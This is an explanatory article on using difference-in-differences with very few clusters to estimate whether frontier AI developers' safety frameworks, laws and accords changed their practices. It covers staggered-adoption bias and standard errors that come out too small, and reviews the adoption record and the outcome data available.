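# Estimating the effect of AI safety requirements when only a few developers adopt them: difference-in-differences with very few clusters

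## How difference-in-differences works when developers adopt in turn

Difference-in-differences (DiD) is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy without an experiment. It takes the change in an outcome among units that adopted the policy and subtracts the change over the same period among units that had not adopted it. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method back to the 1840s and describes it as now the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Most applications concern places or firms, such as states that raise a minimum wage or clinics that join a payment scheme.

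The developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models pose a similar problem. They have adopted safety requirements, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, at different dates. The question is whether a requirement changed what those companies do or whether they would have changed anyway. Comparing one company before and after adoption cannot answer this, because practice across the whole industry shifts from year to year. Comparing adopters with non-adopters on a single date cannot answer it either, because the more careful companies may have adopted first. DiD handles both difficulties, but it relies on some assumptions.

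### Two developers, two periods

Take as the outcome the percentage of a fixed set of harmful requests that a developer's models comply with. (The figures for developers here and below are invented.) At the adopter the rate falls from 20% before the requirement to 12% after it. At the non-adopter it falls from 18% to 15% over the same months. The adopter's change is −8 points, the non-adopter's is −3, and the DiD estimate is the difference, −5 points:

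$$(12 - 20) - (15 - 18) = -5.$$

The two companies can start at different levels because DiD compares each with its own past. The estimate also requires a value for the rate the adopter would have had in the second period if it had not adopted, which nobody can observe. DiD estimates that rate as 20 − 3 = 17, the adopter's first-period rate minus the other company's decline.

That step is legitimate under the *parallel trends* assumption: without the policy, adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount on average. Write $Y_t(0)$ for a developer's outcome in period $t$ without the requirement. Then the assumption is

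$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \text{adopter}] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \text{non-adopter}].$$

No data can confirm this assumption directly, because the left side contains the unobserved quantity. Whether it holds also depends on the scale of measurement (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). If compliance would have halved at two companies, from 20% to 10% at one and from 10% to 5% at the other, the trends are parallel in logarithms but not in percentage points. The assumption can fail among AI developers in several ways, one of which is that companies choose whether to adopt, often for reasons related to the outcome.

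A second assumption, *no anticipation*, is that the policy has no effect before it starts. If a developer tightens its models in the spring because it knows a requirement will take effect in the autumn, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect, and the estimate comes out too small. The usual remedy is to date adoption from the announcement. Another assumption, implicit in the notation, is that one developer's adoption does not affect the others' outcomes.

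Even with four averages and no regression, the analyst must choose how to weight the units in each average. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, comparing 978 counties in states that expanded it with 1,222 in states that had not done so by 2019. With every county counted equally, adult deaths per 100,000 rose by 9.3 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, an estimated effect of roughly +0.1. With counties weighted by adult population, the rises were 3.7 and 6.3, an estimate of −2.6. The first estimate is for the average county and the second for the average adult. Baker and colleagues offer these numbers only as a teaching example, but estimates for the average AI developer and the average user could differ just as much, since one company may have most of the users.

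### Three developers, three periods

In staggered adoption, developers take up the requirement at different dates. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem this creates with the smallest instructive case, which has three units and three periods. Unit A adopts in period 2, B adopts in period 3, and C never adopts. Suppose that without the requirement every developer's compliance rate would fall by 2 points a period, so trends are exactly parallel. Suppose also that the requirement lowers A's rate by 2 points in period 2 and by 8 points in period 3, and lowers B's rate by 2 points in period 3.

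| Compliance rate (%) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopts in period 2) | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| B (adopts in period 3) | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| C (never adopts) | 20 | 18 | 16 |

Three pairs of developers and three pairs of periods give nine two-by-two comparisons. AB21 compares A with B between periods 1 and 2, and the others are named the same way. Six remain after dropping the three in which the requirement creates no contrast: in BC21 neither company has adopted it, in AC32 neither changes status, and in AB31 both adopt it. Karim and colleagues at one point count AB31 among the valid comparisons, but this looks like a slip, since they have already set it aside as uninformative.

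| Comparison | Change at the new adopter | Change at the other developer | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB21 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| AC21 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| AC31 | −12 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| BC31 | −6 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| BC32 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| AB32 | −4 (B) | −8 (A) | +4 | −2 |

The first five comparisons recover the true effect. AB32 is the *forbidden comparison*. It compares B, which is just adopting, with A, which adopted one period earlier and whose own effect is still growing. This subtracts A's further improvement from B's result, so a requirement that lowered compliance everywhere appears to have raised it by 4 points.

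Nobody would make that comparison on purpose. Analysts made it for years through *two-way fixed effects* regression, which explains the outcome by one constant per unit, one constant per period, and an indicator for having adopted:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

With two units and two periods, $\beta$ equals the DiD estimate. With staggered adoption, $\beta$ is a weighted average of all the two-by-two comparisons in which only one unit's treatment status changes, including the forbidden one. Researchers had assumed that $\beta$ equaled the DiD estimate in larger designs too. In *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) found such regressions in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

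Suppose the example had only A and B, without C. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that the regression then returns the simple average of AB21 and AB32. Here that is (−2 + 4)/2 = +1, which has the wrong sign, since every true effect is a reduction. The estimate puts a weight of 1 on A's effect in period 2, ½ on B's effect in period 3, and −½ on A's effect in period 3.

Putting C back helps, though less than one might hope. The weight on each adopter's effect in each period is proportional to

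$$D_{it} - \bar D_i - \bar D_t + \bar D,$$

where $\bar D_i$ is the share of periods in which developer $i$ has the requirement, $\bar D_t$ the share of developers that have it in period $t$, and $\bar D$ the share over the whole table. For the three developers this works out at ½ for A in period 2, ½ for B in period 3, and zero for A in period 3. So the regression gives −2, while the average of the three true effects is −4. No weight is negative any more, but the largest effect in the data has dropped out of the answer.

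Under the same formula, weights turn negative for early adopters late in the data, when most units have already adopted. An industry in which all but one or two developers have adopted is close to that situation. The problem disappears if each developer's effect stays constant from the day of adoption, because A's change between periods 2 and 3 then contains no growing effect and A is an acceptable comparison for B. That seems a strong assumption for a safety requirement, since a testing duty presumably matters more as new models pass through it.

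### Group-time effects

The newer methods start from the effect one wants and build only the comparisons that identify it. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, define the *group-time effect* ATT(g,t) as the average effect, in period $t$, on the units that first adopted in period $g$. Units with the same adoption date form a cohort. Under parallel trends and no anticipation, and leaving aside adjustments for other characteristics,

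$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{cohort } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{comparison group}].$$

The formula takes the cohort's change since the last period before it adopted and subtracts the change over the same span among units that have not adopted by period $t$. This comparison group can be either the units that never adopt or all units that have not yet adopted. It never includes already-treated units.

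The three-developer case has three such effects. With C as the comparison, ATT(2,2) is AC21, ATT(2,3) is AC31 and ATT(3,3) is BC32. Averaging them with equal weights gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2 - 8 - 2) = -4,$$

which is right. B could join C as a comparison for ATT(2,2), since it has not yet adopted in period 2. If C adopted in a fourth period, on the other hand, nothing could be estimated for that period, because no untreated developer would remain.

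C's data enter all three effects, so a change specific to C can distort the average. If C's rate had fallen to 13% rather than 16% in period 3 for a reason of its own, such as a change of model supplier, ATT(2,3) would become −5, ATT(3,3) would become +1, and the average would shrink from −4 to −2. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method removes the forbidden comparison, but it can't average out changes specific to one company, and a cohort of frontier developers is often a single company. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies the same method to open-source software repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, where a cohort can contain many repositories.

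Several other estimators avoid the forbidden comparison by different routes:

- The *imputation* or *two-stage* estimators fit developer and period constants to the not-yet-treated observations only, predict what each adopter would have done without the policy, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome.
- The *interaction-weighted* estimator, from Sun and Abraham's *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), gives every cohort its own coefficient for each period since adoption, measured against the never-adopting or last-adopting cohort, and averages them by cohort share.
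- The *Mundlak regression* keeps a single regression but adds enough interactions between cohort and period for effects to differ, then averages the coefficients.

The methods differ mainly in how many periods before adoption they use as a baseline. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses only the last period before adoption, whereas imputation averages over all of them. Averaging can be more precise, but it requires parallel trends to hold further back. Roth and colleagues report that in their experience the methods usually give similar answers.

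Methods that estimate similar effects can still give different overall figures, because they weight those effects differently. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights each method uses, which can be applied to the three effects above. Two-stage estimation counts each developer-period once and gives −4. The version it lists for Callaway and Sant'Anna averages within each cohort first, then across cohorts, and gives −3.5. The interaction-weighted version averages by time since adoption and gives −5. None of these figures is an error, but with so few effects to combine, an analyst should fix the weights before looking at the results and report the separate effects as well.

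### Why the developer is the cluster

The numbers so far have no measure of uncertainty. To add one, the analyst has to decide what counts as an independent piece of evidence, and it is easy to get this badly wrong with AI developers. A company counts as only one adopter, even if twenty of its models appear in the data and they can answer ten thousand test prompts in an afternoon.

The noise in a developer's measured rate can be split into two parts, as Roth and colleagues do for clusters in general. One part varies from prompt to prompt, and the other is a shock common to everything the company does in that period, such as a new training method or the departure of a safety team. Adding prompts reduces only the first part. Suppose the company-wide shock has a standard deviation of 3 points and the true compliance rate is 20%, so that one yes-or-no prompt has a standard deviation of 40 points.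 With 100 independent prompts, the noise in the measured rate is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points. With 10,000, it is $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 3.03$, and it stays above 3 however many prompts are added. With only one adopter, the estimate includes the full change in that company's shock.

A *cluster* is the unit at which the policy is adopted and within which errors are correlated. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should choose the cluster by how the policy was assigned, not by correlation in the data alone. If whole groups receive the policy together, the group is the cluster, so the developer is the right cluster for a company-wide requirement. If one statute binds five companies on the same day, however, it is doubtful that their five adoptions are independent. The paper also warns against clustering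 automatically. In a simulated data set where each unit got the treatment independently of its group, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one, which was correct, was 0.004.

Economists do not all agree that standard errors should be clustered at the level where the treatment was decided. In the Medicaid example, Baker and colleagues cluster by county although states made the decision, and they concede that this choice is disputable. One defence is to treat each state's shock as fixed and count it as a departure from parallel trends. Applied to AI developers, this approach would yield small standard errors from thousands of prompts, but the company-wide shock would still bias the estimate, and the analyst would have to bound that bias by other means.

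### Rejection rate, coverage and power

The *rejection rate*, one of three measures of how well a method handles uncertainty, is how often a test finds an effect when there is none. For a 5% test it should be 5%. To measure it, Karim and colleagues take real earnings data, pretend that randomly chosen states adopted a law in certain years, and test for an effect. Since the laws are fictitious, any effect they find is false. They repeat this 2,400 times for each design, so a sound 5% test should find an effect in about 120 runs. With few adopters, the usual standard errors are too small, and the number is well above 120.

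*Coverage* is how often a confidence interval contains the true effect. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Measuring coverage requires data in which the true effect is known, so Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues generate 1,000 artificial data sets per scenario, modelled on a staggered payment reform among health providers in Hawaii, and count the intervals that contain the effect they built in.

*Power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose an estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error of 3 points. A test at the 5% level then detects a true effect of 5 points only about 38% of the time, and the effect must be 8.4 points for power to reach the usual 80%. Power means little unless the test's false positive rate is actually 5%, because a test that finds an effect in a third of the cases where none exists will also detect most real effects.

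Low power also weakens the standard check on parallel trends, which is to test whether adopters and non-adopters followed parallel trends before adoption. Roth and colleagues consider a case where the policy has no effect, the two groups drift apart at a steady rate, and estimates are equally precise before and after adoption. If the drift is just large enough for the check to detect it half the time, it will also produce a spurious effect of the policy half the time, instead of the intended 5%. With only a handful of developers, passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the trends were parallel.

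## The record: which developers adopted which safety requirement, and when

To run a DiD, an analyst needs an adoption date for each developer that adopted the requirement, and some developers that never did. The best-documented requirement in AI is the *frontier safety framework*, a public document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

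### Twelve frameworks in seventeen months

The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the twelve frameworks. The third column shows how many of the twelve were still unpublished after that date. The last column shows how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, METR found in the version current in December 2025.

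| Developer | First framework | Still to publish | Elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 11 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 10 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 9 | 9 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | 8 | 5 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 7 | 7 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 6 | 9 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 February 2025 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 4 | 9 |
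| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 3 | 8 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 2 | 6 |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 February 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | 0 | 5 |

Grouped by month of adoption, the twelve companies form six cohorts, five with a single company and one with seven. No other company seems to have joined since. METR counted twelve in the March 2025 edition, and Zhu's September 2026 corpus still has twelve.

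Most of the dates match other records. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same day for its first version. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, agrees with Zhu on the versions then current at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. But it dates Meta's version 1.1 to 14 July 2025. Zhu has archived copies from February and March of that year, so the document can't have first appeared in July. An analyst who used the July date would drop Meta from the February cohort and use it as an untreated comparison for five months after it had adopted. The date for xAI depends on whether a draft counts as adoption, because the February document was a draft and the final version came out on 20 August 2025.

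The February cluster resulted from a shared deadline. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025. Seven companies published their frameworks within about two weeks of the deadline.

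The no-anticipation assumption is hard to believe, because a company that promised in May to publish by February had nine months to change its testing before its official adoption date. Dating adoption from the announcement would remove most of the staggering in adoption dates, because thirteen of the sixteen original signatories would then adopt on the same day. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, and Google DeepMind did so four days before the summit.

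One company's adoption may also have influenced the others. In a post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and credits the policy with some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, and all three companies may have been reacting to the same events. But if its account is right, the non-adopters were partly treated, and a comparison with them would understate the first framework's effect.

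### Who is left for comparison

Until January 2025, at least seven of the twelve developers had not published, so they can serve as a comparison group for the five early adopters for some months. After February 2025, any comparison group must come from outside the twelve.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six Seoul signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, according to a Future of Life Institute sheet. At most, these ten developers could serve as the comparison group, and most have no regular measurement of their safety practices.

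Only four of the companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have no published framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Three are Chinese and one is French, while the five graded adopters are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. Chinese developers are also subject to binding domestic rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which give them stronger baseline accountability on some indicators, according to the 2025 edition of the index. New rules of that kind would change outcomes in the comparison group but not among the adopters, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

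Sources disagree about whether Z.ai belongs in the comparison group. The sheet of Seoul signatories lists its framework as published, with implementation in progress, but METR's page and the 2026 index both show Z.ai as having no framework. Reclassifying Z.ai as an adopter would remove a quarter of the comparison group.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed in full, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing did not make all 22 adopters of a safety requirement, because that chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Seven of the twelve framework publishers signed the chapter: Amazon, Anthropic,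 Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia are not on the list.

Seven against five would be a respectable design by this field's standards, but refusing the code does not exempt a company from the Act, so Meta has to meet whatever obligations the Act places on its models in some other way. Comparing signatories with Meta would therefore estimate the effect of signing when the law applies anyway, which I expect to be small.

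 The Commission's list also gives no signature dates, so it cannot support a staggered design.

The code also makes the framework table harder to interpret. Signatories must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, as Zhu notes, but sending it there does not make it public. Mistral, a signatory with no published framework, may have filed an unpublished one with the office if its models fall under the safety chapter.

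### Laws and accords with a single start date

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it. The term covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute names no companies, and developers often keep their training compute secret, so the number of adopters has to be estimated. The 2026 index lists five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia exceed the revenue threshold and may exceed the compute threshold. That suggests the requirement began applying to between five and eight developers on the same day.

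A single start date rules out the forbidden comparison, but a comparison group is still hard to find. Developers below the thresholds are by definition smaller or less advanced, so there is little reason to expect their practices to follow the same trend as those of covered developers.

All eight of those companies had published a framework at least ten months before SB 53 took effect, so the law turned an existing promise into a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Because the companies were already doing most of what the law requires, its effect on them is likely to be small and hard to detect.

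New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both start on 1 January 2027. According to METR, RAISE requires incident reports within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and more detailed frameworks, but is otherwise quite similar to California's law. Because the state laws cover the same few companies, developers in one state can't serve as the comparison for developers in another, the way employers can in many studies of state laws. New York's law adds requirements for developers that California already regulates, and because Illinois's law starts on the same day for much the same companies, no DiD can separate its effect from that of New York's.

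The newest requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" here means AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI, presumably the same signatory under its parent's name. Stan reports that the six are to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project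 optimism and police yourselves," so it is unclear how much the accord demands.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord. They are better comparisons than most because they are large American companies with their own frameworks, but there are only two of them. The timing is a bigger problem, because the accord's deadline falls one day before the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If a signatory's practices change in early 2027, the accord or either law could be the cause.

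| Requirement | Adoption date | Adopters | Cohorts | Remaining non-adopters | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | September 2023 to February 2025 | 12 | 6 by month | About 10, of which 4 have index grades | Staggered |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024, with later additions | 20 | 16 companies on one day, 4 later | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Almost a single date |
| EU code, safety chapter | From July 2025 | 7 of the 12 framework publishers | Unknown without signature dates | 5 of the 12, still subject to the AI Act | No clean comparison |
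| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 5 to 8 (estimate) | 1 | Developers below the thresholds | Single date |
| RAISE and SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | 1 | Much the same as SB 53 | Single date, companies already treated |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, first deadline 31 December | 6 | 1 | Amazon, Microsoft and smaller or foreign developers | Single date, overlapping with state laws |

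Only the frameworks give a properly staggered design.

### Adopting a framework is not one treatment

A 0/1 indicator for having adopted a framework treats very different documents as the same. Six of the twelve companies' frameworks contained all nine of METR's elements in December 2025, and Cohere's contained four. Three of the twelve had no capability thresholds, and four had no conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria. They calculate that a company that copied every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%.

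Treatment also changes after adoption. Seven of the twelve developers have issued at least one revised version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these changes, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

That figure leaves out 173 commitments that were new in the later versions. If these count as strengthening, the weakened share of all material changes falls to about 48%, although 57 of the additions come from a single Meta revision. Counting changes also doesn't show whether losing a promise to pause training matters more than gaining ten promises about paperwork. Language models did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other models recoded a sample,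 the shares of weakening were similar.

The individual changes are easier to interpret than the totals. Meta's original framework ruled out releasing a model in its "high" risk class, but the April 2026 version allows release once mitigations reduce the risk. xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models may be dishonest and adopted a qualitative test instead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that some of the safeguards at higher capability levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to the 2026 index, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or voided similar pledges.

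Some of the new clauses are themselves a problem for DiD. OpenAI's second version lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Google DeepMind's third version lets it consider risk relative to competitors' models when making deployment decisions, and Anthropic now promises to delay development only while it has a significant lead. These clauses make an adopter's obligations depend on what other companies do, which violates the assumption that one developer's treatment does not affect another's.

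An analyst could try to replace the 0/1 indicator with a measure of strictness, but this would require reading the documents line by line. Zhu calls a change *silent* if the developer's own account of the revision does not identify it. Where such an account exists, 64% of material changes are silent on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one that gives credit for naming the general class of commitment. Version numbers can also fail to reflect changes. In March 2025, less than two months after adopting its framework, Meta replaced it with an altered file still labelled 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

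### What there is to measure

The outcome has to exist before adoption as well as after it, and this is where the record is thinnest.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most regular series. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Of these, 35 carried over from the December 2025 edition, which graded eight companies. Seven outside experts assign the grades, with no fixed weights for the indicators within each domain. The first edition came out in December 2024, so companies that published frameworks in 2023 or 2024 have no grade from before publication, and the February 2025 adopters have at most one.

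The overall grade is also unsuitable as the outcome, because adopting a requirement raises it directly, whatever happens to the company's models. One of its six domains covers the safety frameworks themselves, and other indicators cover whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Grades may also move because of how the institute gathers evidence. In 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the company survey. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. The indicators based on safety benchmarks are more promising, since they measure how models behave, and researchers can sometimes run the same tests on older models.

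The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, started earlier. It uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose about their models, and its three rounds covered ten developers in October 2023, fourteen in May 2024 and thirteen in December 2025. The average score went from 37 to 58 and then back to about 40, but the method changed each time. In the first round the researchers searched for public information themselves, in the second they asked developers to submit it, and for the third they revised the indicators. A DiD can remove the effect of a change in method that affects every developer equally, but not one that helps companies with more to submit, which may well be the adopters. The first round also came a month after Anthropic's framework, so there is no Anthropic score from before it.

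A third source, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses public disclosures to score sixteen companies on their compliance with commitments made from 2023. The average score was 53%. The companies signed in three groups, in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, but they were scored only once, after all of them had signed. The staggered signing dates therefore can't be used for difference-in-differences, which requires changes in scores over time.

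### Has anyone estimated an effect?

A single query of one preprint server found no difference-in-differences study of developers' safety commitments. This doesn't establish that none exists, but if none does, the state of the outcome data would explain why.

The nearest thing to an estimate of SB 53's effect is a before-and-after comparison in Zhu's paper. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, which might be expected to reduce silent changes, meaning those left out of the developer's account of a revision. Zhu split the eight revisions that came with an account at 1 January 2026. The silent share was 60% in the three earlier revisions (92 of 153 changes) and 67% in the five later ones (160 of 239). Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion, because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear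 in both. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

Turning this into a difference-in-differences design would require a developer that the law doesn't cover and that revised its framework and published an account of the changes both before and after January 2026. Zhu's corpus contains no such developer.

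## Theory: why standard errors are too small with few adopters

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the truth. Statistical software estimates it from the scatter in the data, but a few adopters provide very little scatter and a single adopter provides none. With only one adopter, the reported standard error can be a tenth of the correct one. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) explains this problem using a comparison of two averages, which is simpler than DiD but goes wrong for the same reason.

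### The missing term

Suppose each developer supplies one number, and the estimated effect is the average among $N_1$ adopters minus the average among $N_0$ non-adopters. Each number includes an error, meaning whatever else happened at that company. If errors are independent across companies, with variance $\sigma_1^2$ among adopters and $\sigma_0^2$ among non-adopters, the variance of the estimate is

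$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{N_0}.$$

Alvarez and colleagues treat the data as one of many outcomes that could have occurred at the same companies. For example, a safety team that stayed might have left. On this view, estimates have sampling error even when the data cover every frontier developer.

The standard formula estimates each variance from residuals, which here are the gaps between each company's number and its group's average. A lone adopter's number is its group's average, so its residual is zero whatever the data. The estimate of $\sigma_1^2$ is therefore zero, and the reported variance shrinks to the non-adopters' term, which is usually much smaller than the adopter's true term. Estimating the effect uses the adopter's only number, which leaves no data for judging how far off that number might be.

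Suppose there are one adopter and ten non-adopters, and errors have a standard deviation of 4 points in both groups. The true standard error is $4\sqrt{1 + 1/10} \approx 4.2$ points, but the formula typically gives about 1.2. If the adopter comes out 5 points below the non-adopters' average, the estimated effect appears to be more than four standard errors from zero. With the true standard error, it is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable.

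With more adopters, the formula recovers on average a fraction $(N_1 - 1)/N_1$ of $\sigma_1^2$. Alvarez and colleagues simulated the consequences with 100 non-adopters and no true effect:

| Adopters | Average share of $\sigma_1^2$ recovered | Rejection rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 67% | 22% |
| 4 | 75% | 16% |
| 5 | 80% | 15% |

This simulation is a favourable case because its errors are normal and have the same variance in both groups. Alvarez and colleagues stress that the 15% limit with five adopters is not guaranteed to hold in other settings.

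Besides being biased, the estimate of $\sigma_1^2$ with two adopters depends on a single difference between the two companies. If their errors are similar, the standard error comes out close to zero and almost any estimate looks significant. The usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors doesn't account for this. With two adopters, an unlimited supply of non-adopters and normal errors, the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time. Removing the bias completely would only lower that to 30%, and getting to 5% would then take a cutoff of 12.7. Pesaran and Xie (2026) make the general point in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that an unbiased variance estimate doesn't by itself give a valid test.

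### Why DiD has the same problem

When all adopters start on the same date, DiD is the same comparison of two averages, where each developer's number is its average outcome after that date minus its average before. Alvarez and colleagues note that clustering by developer in the full data set gives the same standard error, apart from a small-sample factor, as applying the formula above to one change per developer.

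The zero is harder to see in the full data, because a lone adopter's monthly residuals are generally not zero. But the regression fits a separate constant and a separate effect for that company, so its residuals sum to zero over the months before adoption and again over the months after. The clustered formula adds up each developer's weighted residuals before squaring the sum. It gives one weight to all the months before adoption and another to all the months after, so the adopter's total is zero.

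More months or more test prompts therefore don't help the formula estimate $\sigma_1^2$, though they may make $\sigma_1^2$ itself smaller. Alvarez and colleagues recommend that researchers with a single treated cluster not report clustered standard errors at all.

### The number of adopters, not their share

The problem is the small number of adopters, not their small share of all companies. One adopter among 101 companies is about the same share as 100 among 10,000, but with 100 adopters the standard formula would usually work well, because 100 residuals are enough to estimate $\sigma_1^2$. The usual justification for clustered standard errors, as Roth and colleagues state it, requires large numbers of both treated and untreated clusters, with no minimum for the treated share.

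Adding non-adopters shrinks only $\sigma_0^2/N_0$, the term the formula already estimates. Pesaran and Xie show that the variance of the estimated effect goes to zero only if both groups grow, and that the relative bias of the usual variance estimators depends on the smaller group. In their simulations with two treated clusters, extra untreated clusters made little difference.

With one adopter, adding non-adopters makes the test less reliable, because the reported standard error keeps shrinking while the true one barely changes. Under the same normal, equal-variance conditions as in the table, the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 59% of the time with ten non-adopters, 76% with forty and 84% with a hundred. Widening the comparison group from frontier developers to AI companies in general would therefore make the result look stronger while making a false positive more likely.

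### Few adopters and few developers

Having few adopters is a different problem from having few clusters overall, and it can make a test unreliable even when there are many clusters. Studies of AI developers have both problems. Researchers with few clusters often replace the cutoff of 1.96 with one from the t-distribution, using the number of clusters minus one as the degrees of freedom. For nine developers this raises the cutoff to 2.31, which helps somewhat. For one adopter and 100 non-adopters it raises the cutoff only to 1.98, which is too small a change to fix a test that rejects 84% of the time.

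Having few non-adopters causes the same bias. If the error variances are equal in the two groups, the formula would recover on average 77% of the true variance for the five adopters and four non-adopters graded in the 2026 safety index. For the White House Accord, with six signatories compared against Amazon and Microsoft, it would recover only 58%, mostly because two non-adopters provide so little information about their own errors.

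Having few non-adopters also limits the remedies. Researchers studying one US state's law can use dozens of other states to estimate how much outcomes change without the law, but those studying frontier developers have perhaps ten companies.

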